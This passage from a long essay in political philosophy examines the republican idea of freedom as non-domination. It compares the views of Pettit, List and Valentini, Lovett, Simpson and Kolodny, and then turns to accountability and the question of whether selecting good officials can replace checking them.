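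Pettit's theory distinguishes the two men by whether they could act with impunity. The law has replaced one of the burglar's options with one that carries a penalty, as a fine does for the maid's employer, whereas the giant's options are unchanged. It isn't obvious why the householders should care so much about this difference. Carter and Shnayderman object that being stabbed in the back is a serious loss of freedom with or without impunity, but on Pettit's theory the possibility of being stabbed reduces a person's freedom only if the attacker could escape punishment.

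Moen cites critics who point out that criminals get away with crimes, and that enforcement depends on the motives of officials and on citizens reporting what they see. In Moen's account, Pettit asks only for enough enforcement that people have no good reason to be anxious. He admits that this is vague and sees no way to specify how probable successful enforcement must be. That is sensible, but it brings probability back into the theory. The critics will ask why a good chance that the police will catch the burglar is enough to protect the household, when a far better chance that the giant will stay at home is not.

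Republicans do better to ask what would happen if each man's wishes changed. If both came to hate the household, the burglar would still have a reason to keep away, one he couldn't remove by himself because police and judges supply it, while the giant would have no such reason. The threat of prison won't deter a burglar who hates the family enough to accept the punishment, but it would still deter him after many other changes of heart. The giant's restraint lasts only as long as his indifference. The householders also have some say in what the law forbids, but none in what the giant feels.

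The two men do differ in who controls the restraint, but that has little to do with which of them is more dangerous. A family that mainly wants not to be robbed should still worry more about the burglar.

One sympathetic critic of the theory has proposed repairing it by redefining the power that makes people unfree as the power to decide at will what the rules about interference are. A burglar can break the law against burglary but can't repeal it, while a slaveholder can make new rules for his slave whenever he likes. The proposal handles both cases well and explains why living under someone's rule differs from living near a thief. The giant is still a difficult case, because he could start making rules for the village if he chose to.

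### Freedom as independence

Christian List and Laura Valentini tried to combine the strengths of the two theories in *Freedom as Independence* (2016). They keep the republican requirement that freedom be robust, but they count interference even when it isn't arbitrary. A person is free to do something only if nobody prevents her and nobody has ready power to prevent her, whether justifiably or not. This fits ordinary speech about prisons, because a convict serving a sentence under a democratic law is unfree on their definition. Pettit has to deny that the convict is unfree. In the market example, the landowner makes the potter unfree and the official makes the weaver unfree.

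Their theory needs some limit on which possibilities count. Moen adopts the idea of a socially possible world from List's earlier work. Each such world is defined by a combination of preferences across all the members of a society, and these worlds are only a small part of what is physically possible. A person is unfree if someone interferes with her in a nearby world. How near a world is depends on how easily the other person would succeed if he tried, not on how likely he is to try. Even the kindest slaveholder could easily interfere, so there is always a nearby world in which he does, and his slave is therefore unfree.

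The same is true of interference by almost anyone. Carter and Shnayderman take a passage in which List and Valentini discuss the slave, and substitute a man called Mark and his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. She is very unlikely to do it, but likelihood does not matter in List and Valentini's theory. She would be punished, but they have dropped the impunity condition that allows Pettit to exclude her. It follows that Mark is not free to take a nap, or to do anything else that his death would prevent. The same argument applies to pedestrians, whom any driver could run over, and to diners, whom any waiter could poison.

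Counting only socially possible worlds doesn't help, since those worlds are defined by changes in people's preferences, including the wife's. List and Valentini could instead count only interference that the law permits. That would exclude the stabbing, but it would still include many everyday kinds of interference. Carter and Shnayderman point out that the law allows Mark's wife to go into the bathroom before him and his neighbour to mow the lawn when he wants to sleep.

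Moen thinks the project cannot succeed, because protection consists of interference. Guards and electric fences protect one person by restraining others. If each restraint also makes somebody unfree, no society can give its members both complete non-interference and protection against interference. Republicans can demand some protection because they don't count properly controlled restraints as a loss of freedom. Moen allows that one person at a time might be fully independent, such as a dictator whose subjects were all too tightly constrained to touch him, or Robinson Crusoe on an island that nobody could reach.

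Philosophers now call the general problem "cheap domination". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if domination is unavoidable in social life, it makes no sense to treat it as an injustice. Pettit's condition about impunity avoids this problem in the case of Mark and his wife, but critics have raised a similar worry about coalitions that might form against anyone. Pettit adds in his 2026 paper that, in contemporary theories, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom somewhat.

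Small losses of this kind need not be a problem for the theory, provided that its measure of domination counts them as small. Pettit's measure depends partly on how freely the holder of power can interfere and how little he risks by doing so. By those standards, the gentle giant is among the worst dominators imaginable. Most people would expect him to rank near the bottom, and he would if domination were measured by the likelihood of interference, but a republican cannot use that measure without conceding much of the argument.

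### Domination as the abuse of power

Other critics avoid the problem by defining domination by what powerful people do. Their main example is care. Eva Kittay, a philosopher who writes about people who cannot look after themselves, argues that unequal power between a carer and a dependent is inevitable and can be just. A father, for example, must be able to overpower his two-year-old to keep her out of the road. For Kittay, the relationship becomes domination when someone uses the power against the other person's interests and for no legitimate purpose. Because of her worry about carers, Marilyn Friedman similarly wants to reserve the word for actual or attempted arbitrary interference.

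Ian Shapiro likewise treats domination as an illegitimate exercise of power, so on his account the playground bully dominates only the children he attacks.

Carter and Shnayderman make a similar point about the Patriot Act, an American law that gave the executive new powers. They compare Joe, a white, middle-class Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, with Musa, a devout young Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. List and Valentini's theory implies that the law affects both men's freedom equally. But anyone trying to understand what the law has done to Musa would want to know how likely the government is to use it on him.

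Costa's point that some women escape interference by ingratiating themselves is an objection to any theory of abuse, and Cécile Laborde makes the same objection. Friedman could count an implied threat as attempted interference, but a husband whose wife never contradicts him may not make even an implied threat. Friedman's definition would then imply that the wife had ended his domination by giving him everything he wanted.

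This is a strong reply to Friedman, but it is much weaker against the probability view. Carter describes "anticipated reactions", in which nobody issues a threat but the weaker person foresees a sanction if she stops complying. The wife can contradict her husband or have a peaceful evening, but she probably can't do both. Her expected preclusion is high even if he never acts against her. The measure also yields Shapiro's conclusion, since the bully is very likely to attack some children and very unlikely to attack others. Anyone persuaded by both Shapiro's playground and Costa's and Laborde's appeasers has a good reason to take probabilities into account.

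Fear of unlikely attacks is harder for the probability view to explain. *Being Free Feeling Free* describes young men from racial minorities in the United States and France who fear that the police will arbitrarily arrest or even kill them, and women in London who avoid jogging at dusk for fear of sexual assault. It raises the question of whether they are unfree even if an attack is unlikely. Carter's measure gives some weight to the severity of an attack, since a fatal one would close every combination of actions open to the victim. But if the attack is very unlikely, the measured loss of freedom is still very small. He could add that a woman who stays at home out of fear does not do so freely. A republican would first ask whether an attacker could expect to go unpunished.

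A child with devoted parents does not fear or appease them, and the giant's neighbours do not fear or appease him once they have stopped thinking about him. Costa's and Laborde's objection therefore does not apply to these cases. If power still makes people unfree in them, the reason must be that protection is more than a low probability of harm.

### Whether protection is more than a low probability

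A change to the market example shows where the theories differ. Suppose now that the official is spiteful, and that any closure of the weaver's stall would be an abuse of his position. He wants to close it on half of all days, but the tribunal stops him nine times out of ten. The landowner wants to close the potter's stall on one day in a hundred, and nothing stops him.

| Power holder | Chance that he wants to close the stall | Chance that he succeeds if he wants to | Chance that the stall closes |
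|---|---|---|---|
| Kind landowner, no check | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Spiteful official, checked | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Carter and Kramer care about the last column, which is the product of the other two. Republicans care about the middle column, because they ask what the holder could do if he wanted to. The two sides disagree about whether the first column should count. Carter and Kramer have no reason to discard it, since a man's character is a fact about the world, just as a tribunal is, and may be the more dependable of the two. Republicans leave it out because it records the state of the holder's will. If the potter's risk is low only because the landowner likes her, then on their view she depends on him even for that low risk.

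The liberal can reply that the middle column contains probabilities too. The official succeeds one time in ten, and that figure would rise if the tribunal's members grew lazy or started taking bribes. Relying on several people to do their jobs, as the weaver does, is usually safer than relying on one man's good mood, as the potter does, especially if those people watch each other. But so far the difference is only one of degree.

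To show a difference in kind, republicans have to identify something the tribunal gives the weaver besides better odds against a hostile official. The best candidate is a claim, since she can demand a hearing and the tribunal owes her the stall back if the official has abused his power. The potter can only ask, because nobody owes her the use of the square, even on the 99 days in a hundred when the landowner leaves her alone.

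To test whether this matters in itself, we can make the odds the same. Suppose the official improves until he too closes the stall on one day in a hundred, and closures last equally long in both towns. The two women now have the same chances of doing everything they might want to do. On the probability view, neither would gain any freedom by changing places. Yet the potter would probably still see a reason to move.

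A defender of non-interference can agree that the potter has a reason. Boccacci (2023) argues in *Domination and Freedom* that domination lowers the value of a person's freedom but not its quantity. Berlin would probably say that the potter lacks equality or dignity. On either view, a check can be worth having for more than the risk it removes, but the extra benefit is not more freedom.

If the odds of closure are equal, the weaver loses nothing by having the check. If her odds are 5% and the potter's are 1%, she faces four more closures in every hundred days, and it is hard to tell from the theories whether that is too many. On the probability view, any extra closure makes her less free than the potter, other things being equal, though she might accept the loss for the sake of something else. Pettit wants people to have a wide range of choices as well as protection, so he could object to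 a market that opened only one day in three. But if every closure were properly checked, he could not object that the official dominated anyone.

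## What accountability must include and whether it can be achieved

Republicans agree that an arrangement like the one protecting the weaver's stall, with its published grounds and tribunal, can end domination, but they disagree about which parts of it matter. Lovett and Pettit (2019) acknowledge this disagreement in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Some republicans think the person under the power must control it herself, directly or indirectly. Others would accept control by people who take her side, or by well-designed laws.

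### A ruling group that follows its own rules

Lovett devised a case on which these views disagree. One group in a society gains most of the power and uses it over everyone else, directly and without limit, for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge it. They ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them impartially. It agrees, since it gives up little under rules designed in its favour.

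Suppose the rulers are landed nobles who, until now, have taken as much of their tenants' harvests as they liked. Under the new code, a noble may take at most a fifth. If he takes a quarter, the tenant can sue, and the judges will make the noble return the difference. The tenants had no part in writing the code and cannot amend it.

By the standard Lovett defended in 2010, these nobles no longer dominate their tenants. He argued that power dominates when it is not reliably limited by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The code supplies such limits. A tenant can work out in spring what he will owe in autumn, and no noble can change the sum on a whim. Lovett allowed that democracy might be the most effective way to reduce domination, but he wanted that claim to be argued for rather than built into the definition.

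His answer has a serious drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett was willing to say that even Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, and South African apartheid might no longer count as domination if officials kept strictly to explicit rules. Both would still be oppressive, but for some other reason. Most people would give these regimes as examples of domination, so a definition that can exclude them needs a very strong justification. In *The Well-Ordered Republic* (2022), Lovett treats domination more as a matter of degree, so that any public constraint on one group's ability to frustrate other people's choices might help reduce it. On this view, the code reduces the nobles' domination without necessarily ending it. This is more plausible, but it leaves open how much constraint is enough.

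On Pettit's theory the nobles still dominate, because the tenants have no control over the terms on which the nobles interfere. No single noble can take more than a fifth, but the nobles together can raise the limit to a third whenever they please. The code fails both Pettit's earlier test, that power must track the interests people avow or would readily avow, and his current one, that people must control that power.

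Pettit has difficulty saying what would count as enough control for each citizen, since a single vote controls almost nothing. If he answers that citizens should be content with a fair share of control, he relies on a moral idea, fairness, even though he wants to define domination without first settling what is just.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit sketches how citizens might control a state together. A constitution can stop the state from restricting them too tightly. The rule of law can stop it from singling out individuals, if the laws are general, stable and public and the judges are independent. The state can still choose which uniform laws to impose, and citizens limit that discretion by choosing who governs and by contesting decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

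Pettit thinks such a system is good enough if it passes what he calls the tough-luck test. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind someone's house. She should have good reason to think that this was just bad luck, and not necessarily a sign of ill will towards her. The system can pass the test even if the officials dislike her, provided that it would have produced the same decision anyway when working properly.

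The nobles' code fails this test, since they wrote it to benefit themselves. A country that builds the prison, then the motorway, then the rubbish tip near the same minority is harder to judge, because each decision might pass by itself. Pettit requires citizens to share equally in control, so he could treat a long run of losses as evidence that they don't share it equally, but a minority can lose every vote even under equal voting rules.

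Samuel Arnold and John Harris avoid the problem of sharing out control. They say power is non-arbitrary if it tracks the interests of the public, meaning what is good for all of us as citizens, and they consider this Pettit's earliest and best view. In Lovett's case the code serves the nobles, so Arnold and Harris would also find domination there. But a wiser aristocracy might consult nobody, write the rules that really are best for everyone, and keep to them. It isn't clear that Arnold and Harris can object to this, although the tenants would live entirely under other people's decisions.

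Lovett complains that on such a view, a theory of domination adds nothing once we know what the common good is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that we would still have to make sure the powerful kept to it. This seems right, but it brings back the question of what would hold them to it. People also disagree about the common good, so anyone who loses a dispute over it is likely to feel that she is living by someone else's opinion.

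Rainer Forst, a political theorist in Frankfurt, starts from a right to justification. People subject to a rule can demand reasons for it that they could share as equals, and others dominate them by imposing the rule without such reasons or by leaving them no way to ask. Lovett and Pettit class him as a Kantian republican, because he thinks we owe people freedom from domination whether or not it makes their lives go better. The nobles have no such reason to offer, since the fact that they were stronger when they wrote the rule would persuade only a noble. The tenants also have nowhere to ask for one, because the judges will hear a complaint that a noble took more than his fifth, but not a complaint that tenants should owe him nothing.

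Forst's answer needs a moral theory to sort good reasons from bad ones. It also has to deal with tenants whose parents and priests have taught them that nobles deserve a fifth, and who will not demand a justification but will accept one if they get it. Forst can say that a reason counts only if it would survive free and equal criticism, but then the judgement rests on what the tenants would say in conditions they have never known. Pettit's requirement that people be able to contest decisions has a similar weakness, because this right does little for people who have learned not to use it.

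The philosopher Christopher McCammon sets a narrower test for the kind of power that can amount to domination. Its holder must be able to make refusing worse for someone than complying, whatever that person's aims. Such power is domination to the extent that the holder acts in "deliberative isolation", where only his own sense of what is best decides the matter. Suppose a society lets one man put another in the stocks but forbids him to whip the other man. He may still think a whipping is called for, but his opinion no longer decides whether it happens.

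In the same way, the code makes each noble less isolated. Even if he believes he deserves a quarter of the harvest, the judges will overrule him. But the nobles as a body remain isolated, since they consulted only one another when they wrote the code. Rules that discipline the members of a ruling group can strengthen the group, as they did under Jim Crow. McCammon can therefore explain why the code is a real gain for a tenant with a greedy landlord but does not improve the position of tenants as a class. He needs a way to tell when someone else's judgement really counts. If the nobles invited comments on the code and then ignored them, they would have heard other opinions without giving up any power.

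Kolodny would say that the tenants' complaint is about rank. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) describes the concern with domination as an unstable mixture of two others, a wish for protection against invasion and an objection to social hierarchy. He imagines a country that announces harsher punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Neither group is in more danger, yet the law treats black people as inferior. Lovett's code similarly separates the two concerns, by protecting tenants from their landlords' whims while still treating them as inferior.

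This explains much of what is wrong with the code. But even if the nobles were always polite and claimed no higher rank, the tenants could resent their position because they still couldn't change the rule about the harvest. Pettit's and McCammon's theories explain that complaint better than Kolodny's does.

### Reasons, monitoring, sanctions and removal

Accountability has four components, and a power holder may be subject to some without the others. He may have to give reasons for what he does. Others may monitor his actions. They may be able to sanction him by punishing him or reversing his decisions. They may also be able to remove him from his position.

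Reasons, information and enforcement each achieve little without the others. A master may explain every order to his slaves and listen to their objections, but they can't make him do either. If a prison warden publishes a full record of his beatings, the prisoners know what he does but are no better protected. Voters who can remove a mayor but never find out what he has been doing can only guess whether they should.

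The nobles' code provides for monitoring and sanctions, since tenants can tell when a landlord has taken too much and judges can make him pay it back. The code doesn't require a noble to justify the fifth itself, and nobody can strip him of his privileges. Lovett's 2010 standard requires no more than the code provides. The other writers don't set out their theories in terms of these four components, so the table lists what each theory seems to require.

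| Account | Giving reasons | Being monitored | Being sanctioned | Being removable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovett (2010) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pettit | Yes, when people contest a decision | Yes | Yes | Usually, for governments |
| Arnold and Harris | Only if it keeps power on course | Only if it keeps power on course | Only if it keeps power on course | Only if it keeps power on course |
| Forst | Yes, and on demand | Yes | Enough to make the demand effective | Not in itself |
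| McCammon | Yes, if others' reasons can change the outcome | Yes | Yes, or a shared decision | Not in itself |

The power to remove those in charge matters less than one might expect. A worker doesn't need the power to sack her employer if a tribunal can stop him from sacking her unfairly. For governments, Pettit relies on elections, but Simpson (2017) points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that Pettit's theory does not strictly need them. Suppose officials could discover everyone's political preferences accurately without a vote, and turned them into policy by a method that gave each person equal influence. Suppose also that the public would resist if officials did anything else. People would then have all the control that Pettit asks for. Simpson suggests that search queries, browsing records and social media posts might one day replace ballots.

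Without the public's readiness to resist, that government would merely be responsive, and it could stop responding at any time. The same distinction applies to the other components. Kolodny lists conditions under which officials do not subordinate citizens, including that they act for impersonal reasons and answer to citizens for what they do. Pettit objects that officials might meet these conditions either because a constitution forces them to or because they think they should. A minister who publishes her reasons because she believes in openness leaves the same records as one compelled by statute, but she can stop publishing if she changes her mind. Republicans therefore require that someone other than the minister be able to compel her.

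### The people who enforce the checks

The maid with free Sunday afternoons was not secure when the inspector acted only if he felt like it. Appointing a second inspector to watch the first would help, but someone would then have to watch the second. Pettit notes that Dante, Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant all raised a version of this problem against proposals to set a separate authority over the sovereign. Republicans usually answer that the chain ends with the citizens, who protect themselves from the state by voting, protesting and, if necessary, rebelling, but nobody makes the citizens do these things.

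Dowding's coalition problem makes this answer look dangerous as well as incomplete, because citizens who can combine to protect someone could also combine to oppress her. List and Pettit's reply relied on the idea of a group agent, a body that has shared intentions and a way of acting on them, as a company does. Simpson saw that this reply does not settle the matter for republicans, because the citizens who are meant to control the state are not a group agent either. They have no way to form shared intentions except through the state itself. If they can bring down a government without being organized, an unorganized crowd may also be able to ruin a neighbour.

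Simpson develops the point with a slave who has three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, the first master wants a partner to help him interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse. The slave is clearly at the mercy of the kind masters, since either could change his mind. In another version, all three are kind, so two would have to change their minds before they could interfere. Simpson argues that they still dominate the slave, for reasons that republicans themselves give. It is still sensible for the slave to stay in their favor, and only their own wills stop them from interfering.

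A less artificial example is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a village well that the upper castes also use. Within living memory, people in rural India have lynched Dalits for doing this. The man is strong and carries a knife, so he can deal with a single attacker, but if an angry Brahmin looks for helpers, the man's safety depends on the bystanders not joining in. If all the villagers came to reject caste, he would draw his water without thinking of danger, but only their convictions would have changed. On the strict republican view, the convictions of the powerful don't make anyone free, so Simpson concludes that the villagers would still dominate him. By the same reasoning, every community dominates each of its members, including kings and generals, even if everyone in it is a saint. Gentle giants are rare and a state could restrain them, but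 anyone who lives in society is surrounded by people who could combine against her.

A republican might say that domination always requires some particular agent who could interfere at will. Kolodny offered republicans a test along these lines in a draft of *Being Under the Power of Others*, a chapter published in 2019. On this test, a person has the power to interfere with another if he would succeed if he decided to, holding everyone else's will fixed. When all three masters are kind, none of them would succeed, so none dominates.

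Simpson replies that, by this test, no citizen has the power to resist the government, just as no one on a beach has the power to save a drowning man who can be reached only by a human chain. Yet the bathers can save him together. Simpson therefore adds a test for groups, under which a group has the power to do something when its members would succeed if they all decided to act together. The bathers pass this test, and so does a people confronting its government, but so do the three kind masters. Republicans then face a dilemma. If unorganized people can have power together, they dominate each individual. If they can't, the citizens do not control the state, and it dominates everyone.

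As Simpson describes the draft of Kolodny's chapter, it argues that on republican assumptions the state itself dominates its citizens, because an equal but tiny share in a collective decision does not give a person control over it, and law cannot protect anyone unless people choose to apply it. Kolodny took this as a reason to replace the ideal of non-domination with one of non-subordination. In his 2023 book he also took up Simpson's argument, asking whether you would suffer interference if every other individual and organization willed it. He thought the answer was quite plausibly yes. Adding another guardian doesn't change that answer, because the guardian would be one of those individuals or organizations.

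### Groups that are able to act together

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group can want to do something together and still be unable to do it. Suppose a woman runs through a local park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her, but one alone could not. Two of them would gladly attack her together, but they can't unless each knows that the other is willing and both know of a time and place to meet. Finding out is risky because, in a reasonably healthy society, someone who proposes an assault is likely to find that nobody will join him.

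Lovett and Pettit call a group a capable team if its members, as soon as they shared a wish to interfere, would know that the others were willing and know a way to act on it. Any other collection of people is only a potential team, which can't yet interfere but might become able to. Lovett later used the term "latent team" for people who have already solved the problems of acting together or are about to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. Any diner who orders him out can count on the support of the other diners and the staff. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a black customer in a southern American café in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate her even if they let her drink her coffee, because they all know that if one of them tells her to leave, the rest will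 back him up.

This is a good answer to the claim that every possible gang dominates everybody. The theory can now explain why the runner's position differs from that of the woman in the café. It works less well for Simpson's village, where people know each other and meet at the well every day. If they all turned against the man with the bucket, they would soon find out, and they would need no plan beyond walking over to him. By Lovett and Pettit's definition they seem to be a capable team, however firmly they reject caste. A republican would have to say that they still dominate him, or find something besides their convictions that prevents them from acting.

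Lovett and Pettit accept that the three kind masters would dominate the slave if they lacked only a shared wish. They also discuss masters who could not yet act together but could easily become able to. The slave might then reasonably fear and defer to them although, on this account, they do not dominate him. He fears the probability that they will organize. This is uncomfortable for republicans, who object to the kindly master partly because his slave must live with such fear, and who criticize liberals for tying freedom to probabilities. Moen thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure.

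Simpson also charges that the people as a whole can dominate an individual. Lovett and Pettit answer that citizens may be able to act together for one purpose but not for another. In a healthy democracy, someone who protests against an unconstitutional act can expect support, because civic groups are watching the government and people remember earlier protests that worked. Someone who tries to rouse the country against a harmless individual can expect opposition, because the norms that help people unite against an unconstitutional act hinder them from uniting against such a person.

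In his 2026 paper, Pettit makes the same point in terms of plans. A local council can work out a new plan for whatever danger arises, but the lifeguards it hires have plans for only a few situations, such as a swimmer with cramp or one being carried out to sea. The people are like the lifeguards because the constitution gives them ways to vote, sue and protest, but no way to gang up on one citizen. Similarly, following the rules of the road enables drivers to avoid collisions with each other, but not to hunt down cyclists as a group.

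Kolodny had already objected that the people would not need a plan of attack, because they could just stop restraining the state and it would carry out the attack. Pettit calls this a bad argument, because a plan for checking the government does not include a plan to stop checking it, any more than drivers have a plan for abandoning the rules of the road.

His answer overlooks that a protest needs thousands of people who expect one another to come, while staying at home takes no coordination. Lovett and Pettit themselves describe apathetic democracies, where citizens are too comfortable to care about abuses. Pettit could say that in such a country the state dominates the victim and the people merely fail to help her. Even if the people don't dominate her, she still depends on enough of them being willing to protest. Elections also give a majority a ready-made way to coordinate, which it can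 use to choose a government that has promised to persecute someone. A constitution may forbid the persecution, but it will have little effect unless judges, officials and voters uphold it.

### Whether many people's goodwill differs from one person's

The runner in the park is safe from her two hostile neighbours because they dare not look for accomplices when most people would be appalled. Her safety therefore rests partly on other people's decency. Yet Lovett and Pettit agree with Simpson that virtuous self-restraint does not remove domination. They can hold both views if they distinguish the restrained person from those who restrain him. My conscience is self-restraint for me, but for a neighbour who wants my help with an assault, it is an external obstacle that he can't remove by changing his own mind.

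There is a real difference between a kind master and a town full of decent people. The master's slave loses his liberties if one person has a change of heart, while in the town no single person's change of heart is enough, so nobody can grant or withhold permission. Simpson considers this reply and finds it unmotivated. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, he asks, why should it matter whether one person or twenty would have to agree to it, when a mob can be more frightening than a master?

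It matters partly because it affects how people have to live. A slave can study his master's moods and flatter him, but nobody can flatter a whole town, and ordinarily nobody needs to. Members of an unpopular minority, however, may watch how they speak and dress in front of everyone, because any stranger who takes offence may have the support of everyone else on the street. The number of other people does not reassure them. The runner is protected because her neighbours would not back each other in an attack, as the customers in the southern café would.

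The same condition applies to dispersed goodwill, which is more dependable only to the extent that the people who hold it would not all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a tenant relies on one judge, who has a 1% chance of turning against him in any year. If he relied instead on five such judges, and lost their protection only when at least three turned, his risk would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000, provided they decided independently. But if all five believe the same rumour about him, they will turn together, and his risk may be close to 1% again.

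A difference in kind therefore exists, but it is smaller than republicans usually claim. They contrast protection that depends on someone's goodwill with protection that depends on no one's, which no society offers. A society can offer protection that does not depend on the goodwill of the power holder or of any other single person. Many of the people who provide it will act from habit, ambition or fear of their colleagues, and need not be especially good. Simpson doubts that these motives are enough by themselves, because the temptation to join in wrongdoing is permanent and widespread.

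Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue, the willingness of ordinary people to refrain from wronging others and to take a fair-minded part in public life. He borrows Skinner's contrast between Hume, who held that sound institutions make for good government, and Machiavelli and Montesquieu, who thought that even the best institutions cannot restrain corrupt men. Simpson sides with Machiavelli and Montesquieu against Pettit, whose theory he reads as relying on institutions alone. *Domination and Enforcement*, a later paper that takes up Simpson's challenge, favors the state less than either Simpson or Pettit does. It suggests that if enforcement is in itself regrettable, a world without a state would be best for individual freedom, if only we could get to it.

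Republicans can accept much of what Simpson says about virtue. They can agree that a law is useless unless enough people are willing to apply it, and still deny that a ruler's own kindness can replace the law. But they would have to give up the idea that external checks work regardless of anyone's character, and say more about whose character matters.

The tenant in Lovett's case depends on the judges. Lovett stipulates that they are independent, but someone has to appoint them, and someone has to collect the grain when a noble loses. If nobles do both, everyone the tenant depends on has the same interest in letting the landlord keep the grain. A court that included tenants would also depend on its members' willingness to act, but some of them would have their own harvests to protect.

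## Whether choosing good people can replace checking them

The tenants' court depends on the character of its members, so it might be simpler to look for good character in the landlord. If villagers could reliably choose a landlord who would never take more than his fifth of the harvest, the court would have little to do. He would still dominate them, according to the conceptual claim. But the practical claim, that good intentions do not last, is about how people behave, and political scientists and economists have tested parts of it.

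### Picking people who already want the right things

In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2009), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge contrasts two ways for voters to get what they want from a representative. In the sanctions model, the representative's aims differ from the voters', but she does what they want because they can vote her out. In the selection model, voters elect someone who already shares their aims and mostly leave her alone.

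Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, had already called this second kind of representative "gyroscopic", because she keeps to her own direction. Voters change how the legislature behaves by electing her, rather than by changing how she behaves. Mansbridge compares her to a racehorse that wants to run, which is a better bet than one that needs the whip.

The model requires that the candidate want, for her own reasons, to act much as the voters would like, and that the voters have good information about those reasons or about past conduct that reveals them. When both conditions hold, voters who put more effort into choosing a candidate can put less into monitoring her. A working-paper version, Mansbridge (2008), adds that selection is efficient when the person chosen faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly.

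A town that sends an envoy abroad to negotiate a treaty can't easily check her work. She will receive offers that nobody foresaw, and she can't write home about each one. If she returns with a poor treaty, the town won't know whether a better one was available. Detailed instructions would keep her from adapting to the offers she receives, and punishing her for a bad result might mean punishing her for bad luck. The town does better to send someone who shares its concerns. A water meter reader is at the other extreme, since everyone knows what he should write down and anyone can check it.

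The envoy's aims must also stay the same after she leaves. Her good conduct at home is poor evidence of how she will act abroad if foreign courts change people, or if she behaved well only because her neighbours were watching.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, reached a similar conclusion by looking at voters' choices. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) calls one person accountable to another if he is obliged to act on her behalf and she can reward or sanction him for how he does it. Voters have that power over politicians, but it is difficult to use purely as punishment. If a mayor has been lazy for a year, removing him won't undo that. A voter who still expects him to do slightly better than his challenger does best to keep him, and a mayor who knows this has less to fear from being lazy. If his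 laziness convinces her that he is the wrong sort of person for the job, she will remove him, but to get a better mayor rather than to punish this one.

Meirowitz (2003), in *Accountability and representation in repeated elections with uncertain policy constraints*, reports that Fearon thinks selection is the more plausible account of elections when voters believe they can observe and interpret very little of what politicians do, and when candidates differ in ways that voters can partly detect. The first condition makes the second harder to meet, because a voter who can't judge a mayor's conduct in office has lost one of the best sources of evidence about his character and must rely on how he behaved when he had less power.

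Meirowitz built a model to show why choosing the best candidate may not be enough. Two parties compete for office. One cares only about security and the other only about privacy, while the voter wants some of each. Only the party in power knows how much privacy it must give up for a given amount of security. The voter sees the policy but can't tell whether it is a sensible compromise or reflects the party's bias. If she always re-elects the party closer to her own views, it has no reason to compromise. She does better if she re-elects either party only when its policy could have been right for her in some circumstances. Even then, her control is partial, because a party can sometimes pass off a biased policy as a necessary one.

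Neither party in the model shares the voter's aims, so the model does not refute Mansbridge, whose ideal representative does share them. But it shows that relying on selection alone can be a mistake when the best candidate is only roughly aligned with the voters, as is usually the case.

In a passage quoted in *Measuring representation* (2016), Mansbridge puts selection at the core of the system but keeps sanctions at its periphery, where they correct lapses lightly and in the most important places. She borrows a distinction between police patrols, which look for wrongdoing all the time, and fire alarms, which citizens set off when they come across it. She thinks fire alarms will often be enough where officials are mostly honest. She confines her argument to relatively uncorrupt democracies and says that voters must find it fairly easy to remove a representative. The benevolent master therefore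 falls outside even this sympathetic account of selection, because his slave did not choose him and can't replace him.

### Designing institutions for knaves

David Hume gave constitution makers the opposite advice in his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He wrote that in designing checks "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except his private interest. He didn't think this was true of most people, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact.

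Hume gave two reasons why a political body can behave worse than its members do in private life. The first is that concern for reputation makes most people behave decently in private but works badly in politics, where a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore his opponents' criticism. The second is that assemblies decide by majority, so if self-interest moves most of a senate, it determines what the whole senate does. An assembly can therefore act like a knave even though many of its members are honest, and a constitution that assumes the worst may be realistic about institutions even if it is unfair to individuals.

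James Madison made the best-known version of the argument in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), one of the essays defending the proposed American constitution. If men were angels, he wrote, no government would be necessary, and if angels governed men, the government would need no controls. He called dependence on the people the primary control, but thought "auxiliary precautions" were also necessary. He wanted ambition to counteract ambition, so each branch would have the means to resist the others, and its members would have personal motives to do so.

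Madison cared about choosing good rulers, though people often quote him as if he didn't. In *Federalist* No. 57, he argues that a constitution should first obtain rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous while they hold office. He and Mansbridge therefore disagree mostly about how strict the precautions should be.

How well screening keeps out dishonest people depends partly on how many applicants are honest. Suppose a town screens applicants for treasurer with a test that nine out of ten honest people and three out of ten dishonest people pass. If 80 of every 100 applicants are honest, 72 honest people and 6 dishonest ones pass, so a treasurer chosen from this group has a 1 in 13 chance of being dishonest. If only 50 are honest, 45 honest people and 15 dishonest ones pass, and the chance rises to 1 in 4.

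Suppose a dishonest treasurer steals 100 coins a year, and an annual audit costs 4 coins and prevents half the theft. With the better applicants, the audit saves an average of 3.85 coins a year (50 × 1/13), slightly less than it costs. With the worse ones, it saves 12.5 coins. Good selection can therefore make a check not worth paying for. But if a dishonest treasurer could take 10,000 coins, the audit would save about 385 coins a year even with the better applicants. Hume's advice is strongest where one bad choice would do great damage, because no realistic test of character is accurate enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

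The calculation relies on three questionable assumptions: that the test works equally well on everyone, that the treasurer's character never changes, and that audits don't affect honest people.

### How officials behave when someone can punish them

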